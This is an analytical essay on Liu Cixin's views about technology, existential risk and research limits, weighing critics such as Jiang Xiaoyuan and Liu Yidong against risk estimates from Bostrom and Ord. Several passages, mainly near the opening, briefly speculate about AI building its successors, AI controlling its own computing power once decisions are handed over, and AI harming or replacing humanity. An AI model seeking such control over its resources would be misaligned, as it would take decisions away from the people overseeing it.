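According to the column, Liu thought intelligence could increase rapidly if AI helped to create the next generation of AI. He noted that today's models, which learn from huge amounts of data, come from only one line of research. Other researchers have tried to build AI from logical rules, or by varying programs and selecting the best, as in evolution. Liu had expected one of these approaches to succeed first. If one of them now made a major advance and were combined with existing models, AI might leap further ahead than anyone expects.

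The column then suggests that a shortage of computing power might protect people, since humans might eventually be unable to supply enough for AI to keep improving. It is unclear whether this idea is Liu's or the firm's. The protection looks weak in any case, because companies will build more computers as long as they expect to profit from them, and a better-designed AI might need less computing power. If people do hand over most important decisions, AI might also decide how much computing power it gets.

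Liu's other suggestions are just as general. He wants society to change how it distributes income, but he doesn't say who would own the machines or pay people who no longer work. He doesn't say which decisions people should refuse to hand over, although his warning about a road with no return makes the question urgent. He also doesn't estimate how likely AI is to harm or replace humanity. His most definite forecasts are about writing. He told reporters in 2025 that AI could in theory replace science fiction authors in 10 or 20 years.

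Governments could use computing power to control AI by restricting how much of it developers may use. But a strict limit would make some AI research impossible, and in 2018 Liu opposed forbidden zones in science. He does not say in these interviews whether he would make an exception for AI.

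## The case against Liu and what the disagreements turn on

Two Chinese historians of science have given reasons to reject Liu Cixin's position. Jiang Xiaoyuan told him in 2007 that technology cannot settle every question and that survival does not justify every act. Liu Yidong argued in 2020 that some knowledge is too dangerous to create.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan's refusal

Liu and Jiang, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, talked in Chengdu in August 2007, and the magazine *New Discovery* published their conversation as "Why is humanity worth saving?" Liu called himself a fanatical believer in technology and said he couldn't think of any problem that sufficiently advanced technology couldn't solve.

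Jiang offered the purpose of life as a counterexample. Liu replied that science could remove the desire for an ultimate purpose from people's brains, so they would no longer need to search for one. Jiang thought this technique would be evil whoever used it. The reply also weakens Liu's claim, because somebody still has to judge whether removing a desire counts as solving the problem. If it does, the claim means very little, since a strong enough sedative would also solve most problems.

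*The Identity Vacillation of a Technological Elite* (Fan, 2015) connects Liu's ideas to a debate in 1990s China between humanism and scientism, the belief that science can answer every important question. Fan finds Liu wavering between the two in his story "The Poetry Cloud", in which a godlike alien tries to surpass the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai by generating every possible poem. The alien succeeds in generating them but cannot write a program that picks out the good ones, which illustrates Jiang's position well.

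Liu then said that in a great catastrophe, technology could organise people in ways that ordinary morality forbids, sacrificing some to save the rest. Jiang answered that accepting mind control now to prepare for a disaster that might never come would itself be a disaster.

Liu responded with a thought experiment that Chenchen Zhang (2024) calls infamous in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*. He asked Jiang to imagine that the two of them and the woman chairing the event were the last people alive, and that the men had to eat her to survive. Jiang said he would not. Liu called this irresponsible, because civilisation would vanish with them. He said that choosing inhumanity now would give humanity a chance to be reborn later.

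Jiang thought refusing to eat her was the more responsible choice. He argued that people who ate her would throw away the humanity their ancestors took so long to acquire, and cut themselves off from Shakespeare and Einstein. He asked why anyone should then save them. He wanted all three to look for another way out, but Liu had assumed there was none.

Taken literally, the example fails because two men cannot repopulate the Earth. Liu could fix this by changing the numbers, but the example has two other weaknesses. Zhang points out that only the men get to choose, while the woman is merely part of their dilemma. The example also assumes that everyone knows the killing will work. People in real emergencies seldom know this, and those who overestimate the danger may kill someone needlessly.

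Jiang objects both that killing her would be wrong whatever the consequences and that it would destroy what the men hoped to save. The second objection is less certain, because their descendants might recover the decency the men had lost. Liu's hope of a rebirth answers only that objection.

### Knowledge that nobody can take back

Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, argues directly for the limits on research that Liu Cixin rejects. Liu Yidong works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and studies what he calls "destructive knowledge", the core principles and techniques behind anything that could cause a devastating disaster. His examples include nuclear fission and gene editing. He classifies knowledge by the damage its worst use could do, so a discovery that saves many lives can still count as destructive.

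The argument has four premises:

1. The benefits of a frontier technology do not cancel its harms. Nuclear medicine, for example, cannot make up for a nuclear war.
2. The growth of knowledge is irreversible. People can dismantle warheads, but they cannot destroy the knowledge of how to build them.
3. Somebody will tend to use what scientists discover, especially if a rival might use it first.
4. Research leads to more research and never reaches a natural end.

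From these premises he concludes that the danger keeps accumulating, and that a devastating catastrophe becomes ever more likely until it happens.

Liu Yidong also lists ten weaknesses in existing safeguards. Laws differ between countries, so an American team went to Mexico to use a "three-parent" fertility technique that the United States did not allow. Personal responsibility is not enough either, since Otto Hahn was doing respectable science when he discovered nuclear fission. He thinks nuclear deterrence has survived several close calls by luck and would work even less well for biological weapons, which need no scarce materials. He cites official American figures showing that leaks from biological laboratories rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010. The number of laboratories was also growing, and better reporting may explain part of the rise.

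He argues against the slogan that science has no forbidden zones. People who defend it usually accept that technology needs some limits. But he argues that if discoveries reliably lead to applications, banning an application comes too late, so the research itself needs limits. He proposes a worldwide system that would license scientists in high-risk fields, trace their published results and permanently exclude those who break the rules.

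His own analysis gives reasons to doubt that this would work. He argues that authorities cannot recognise a dangerous field early enough to close it, and cannot stop the research once the danger is clear. A narrow forbidden zone would be easy to establish, but only a broad one would be effective, and that would be hard to establish. Countries whose laws now differ would also have to agree on a single system and enforce it everywhere.

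The first premise is also too strong. Nuclear medicine does nothing to prevent nuclear war, but a quickly made vaccine could directly reduce the harm from an engineered virus. The philosopher Liu Xiaoting (2020), in *风险本质与发展转型*, sides with Liu Yidong and calls it suicidal to keep treating the problems of old technology with new technology. The ozone layer is a partial counterexample. Chemists found substitutes for the gases that were destroying it, and an international treaty made companies switch by banning the old gases. New technology helped solve a problem that technology had caused, but so did the ban, so the example does not fully support Liu Cixin either.

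Liu Yidong also argues that the optimists' mistake would be worse than the pessimists'. If the pessimists are wrong, they will have delayed progress, but if the optimists are wrong, people may lose their last chance to correct the error. He says humanity has a long time ahead of it, so a few decades make little difference. This is a good argument for a pause if waiting is fairly safe, but Liu Cixin doubts that it is.

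### Is science slowing?

Liu's warning about the present depends on his claim that science has slowed outside information technology. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues provide some support in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

In the United States, growth stayed fairly steady or fell while the number of researchers rose enormously, so each researcher was contributing less. Research productivity across the economy halved about every 13 years. Continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

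These results support Liu's comparison of discoveries to fruit on a tree, but not his treatment of computing as an exception. Chips improved quickly because companies kept adding researchers, even though each improvement was harder to find than the last. Other fields might also have advanced faster with that much effort.

Teresa Fort and colleagues challenged this interpretation in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). Using decades of records on American firms, they found that researchers had become more productive at generating patents, and they attributed weaker growth largely to other causes. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but so is economic growth, which also depends on factors such as trade and the age of the workforce.

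Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations instead, in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023). They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on an index from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later work cites it without citing the earlier papers it built on, which suggests it replaced them. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average may have fallen because scientists were publishing far more ordinary papers.

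Holst and colleagues (2024) found that databases list no references for many older papers, and that such a paper automatically gets the highest score if anyone cites it. They argued that these faulty records produced most of the decline. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after correcting for the missing references. The size of the decline is in dispute, so Bloom and colleagues offer Liu better evidence.

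All these data come from before AI began to solve major research problems, and mathematics is not stagnating now. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three a day later over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed the next month. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

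Other sciences may not speed up as much, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a drug is safe. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages such as testing. If testing takes 80% of a project's time and AI reduces everything else to nothing, the project will still take 80% as long as before.

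Space travel involves even more slow physical work. In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to travel beyond low Earth orbit since 1972. They didn't land, and nobody has yet lived on another world. Liu is still right that crewed exploration has fallen far short of what people expected in the 1960s, but he can no longer treat that shortfall as a sign of how science as a whole is doing.

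### Which path carries more risk?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the outcome Liu fears, permanent stagnation, as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. Humanity would survive but never reach technological maturity, which means coming close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that are physically possible. A comfortable civilisation that permanently stopped advancing before that point would count, even if nobody suffered.

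However, Bostrom does not support hurrying. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he argued that on a utilitarian view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The universe will last so long that settling space late would lose little compared with never settling it. Liu therefore needs to show that a halt would be permanent or that it would be dangerous while it lasted. A global authority strong enough to enforce Liu Yidong's bans might make a halt permanent, but a pause with a fixed end would be less likely to become permanent.

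The danger of waiting is easier to estimate. Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave rough figures in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. As an illustration, compare this with a single technological gamble that has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, which is also Ord's estimate for AI over the next century. If the risk per century is *p*, the number of centuries *n* that it takes to accumulate the same danger is

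*n* = ln 0.9 / ln(1 − *p*).

For natural risk, *n* is about 1,050 centuries, or 105,000 years. Asteroids are therefore a reason to leave Earth eventually, but not to take such a gamble soon.

Liu's case is stronger if he points to dangers people have already created. The following table applies the same formula to two of Ord's other estimates, assuming each risk stays constant.

| Source of danger | Risk per century | Time to accumulate a 10% risk |
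|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | about 105,000 years |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | about 10,500 years |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 310 years |

The last row probably overstates the danger of a halt, because Ord's figure allows for further advances in biotechnology. But a halt could also raise the risks if, as Liu Cixin expects, countries fought over resources they could no longer increase. Liu Yidong's second premise supports Liu Cixin's view, because if nobody can destroy dangerous knowledge, a halt to research would leave people living with it indefinitely, without the better defences that research might have provided.

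Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell develop a similar idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), an economic model in which faster growth can lower total risk. In its simplest version, the danger at any moment depends on the current level of technology. If *δ* is the danger per year, the chance of surviving is

exp(−∫ *δ* d*t*).

Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity must pass through a period in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% per year. If the period lasts 200 years, the total risk is about 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. Stopping partway would be the worst choice, because the danger would continue until catastrophe came.

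Their second reason is that it makes sense for people to spend more on reducing risk as they get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. The risk may then rise at first and fall later.

This result assumes that safety spending works and that governments choose it wisely, but Liu Yidong's ten weaknesses are reasons to expect that they won't. It also assumes that the danger comes mainly from living with a technology rather than from inventing it. If the first attempt to build something has a 10% chance of killing everyone, building it sooner doesn't make it safer, and haste could increase the risk by leaving less time for precautions. AI may be dangerous in this way, so the model is least reassuring about AI, in which Liu Cixin now places so much hope.

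The same figures can justify a pause but not a permanent halt. Even at 1 in 30 per century, waiting 30 years would carry a risk of only about 1%. If researchers used the time to reduce the 10% gamble to 8%, the delay would be worth it. A halt of several centuries would be much harder to justify. Liu's argument is therefore strong against permanent bans on research that could make people safer, but weak against temporary limits on one dangerous technology.

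The calculation counts every existential catastrophe as equally bad, which Liu might not accept, given his openness to a future that belongs to AI.

### What has to survive

Another category on Bostrom's list, flawed realisation, may cover Jiang's worry. It describes a humanity that reaches technological maturity, but in a form that is dismally and irreparably bad. A civilisation that survived by abandoning everything worth saving might be an example. If so, a ranking of dangers cannot treat survival and morality as separate, because some ways of surviving would themselves be existential catastrophes.

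Liu answered in 2007 that human nature has always changed. He said that Stone Age people and modern people would regard each other as inhuman, so nobody should refuse a change just because it would make their descendants unfamiliar. This is a fair warning against treating present customs as the limit of what is human, but it doesn't show that every change is acceptable, and people can welcome strange descendants without agreeing to kill someone for them.

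Zhang quotes a later comment by Liu about Cheng Xin, a character in the Three-Body trilogy whose moral scruples help bring about humanity's destruction. Liu thinks she cares about her own conscience and not about the consequences. He says truly selfless people would think of humanity as a whole, and that sacrificing one's conscience is much harder than sacrificing one's life. He is partly right, since a person can refuse a terrible choice just to avoid feeling guilty. In Liu's thought experiment, however, the men give up their consciences while the woman gives up her life, so theirs is hardly the greater sacrifice.

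The trilogy makes this kind of ruthlessness look necessary because Liu decides what the alternatives are. In the third volume, governments outlaw research on light-speed travel, partly because they fear that the super-rich will abuse it. Cheng Xin stops a secret programme from using force to defy the ban. When aliens later destroy the solar system, she and a friend escape in one of the few ships based on that programme's work. Zhang objects that the plot repeatedly makes humane choices lead to destruction, and that this leaves little room for politics. A real government that feared abuse by the super-rich could decide who gets a place on the ships instead of banning them.

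Callahan (2023), in *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction*, finds the same problem in *The Wandering Earth*, in which a world government moves the planet with enormous engines fuelled by rock from its crust. Callahan says the story presents nearly all political discussion of the plan as misinformation or terrorism. He concludes that Liu's science saves the human species while destroying the Earth and sacrificing many of its people. This may be true of the story, but Callahan is too quick to infer Liu's own beliefs from it, since Liu defended environmental protection at the UN.

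Liu's political remarks are better evidence that he accepts serious moral compromises in the real world. In a 2019 interview that both critics cite, he said that loosening up China a bit would have terrifying consequences. Callahan also notes his support for the Chinese government's policies towards Muslims in Xinjiang. Zhang traces the remark about loosening control to Liu's preoccupation with survival, although someone could fear disorder without having any view about the fate of the species. People who are told that survival is at stake still have good reason to ask who decided that it was and who will have to make sacrifices.

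Kaminski raises this concern about plans to leave Earth in general. He argues that their advocates claim to act for humanity's long-term benefit and use that claim to dismiss humanist ethics as a relic. But people could settle space without giving up those ethics. They could do it slowly, with volunteers, while most people stayed on Earth and looked after it. Jiang himself told Liu that the best preparation for a great catastrophe would be the ability to move large numbers of people between the stars, and a new home for them. He and Liu disagreed only about what people may justifiably do to one another if the catastrophe comes before that is possible.
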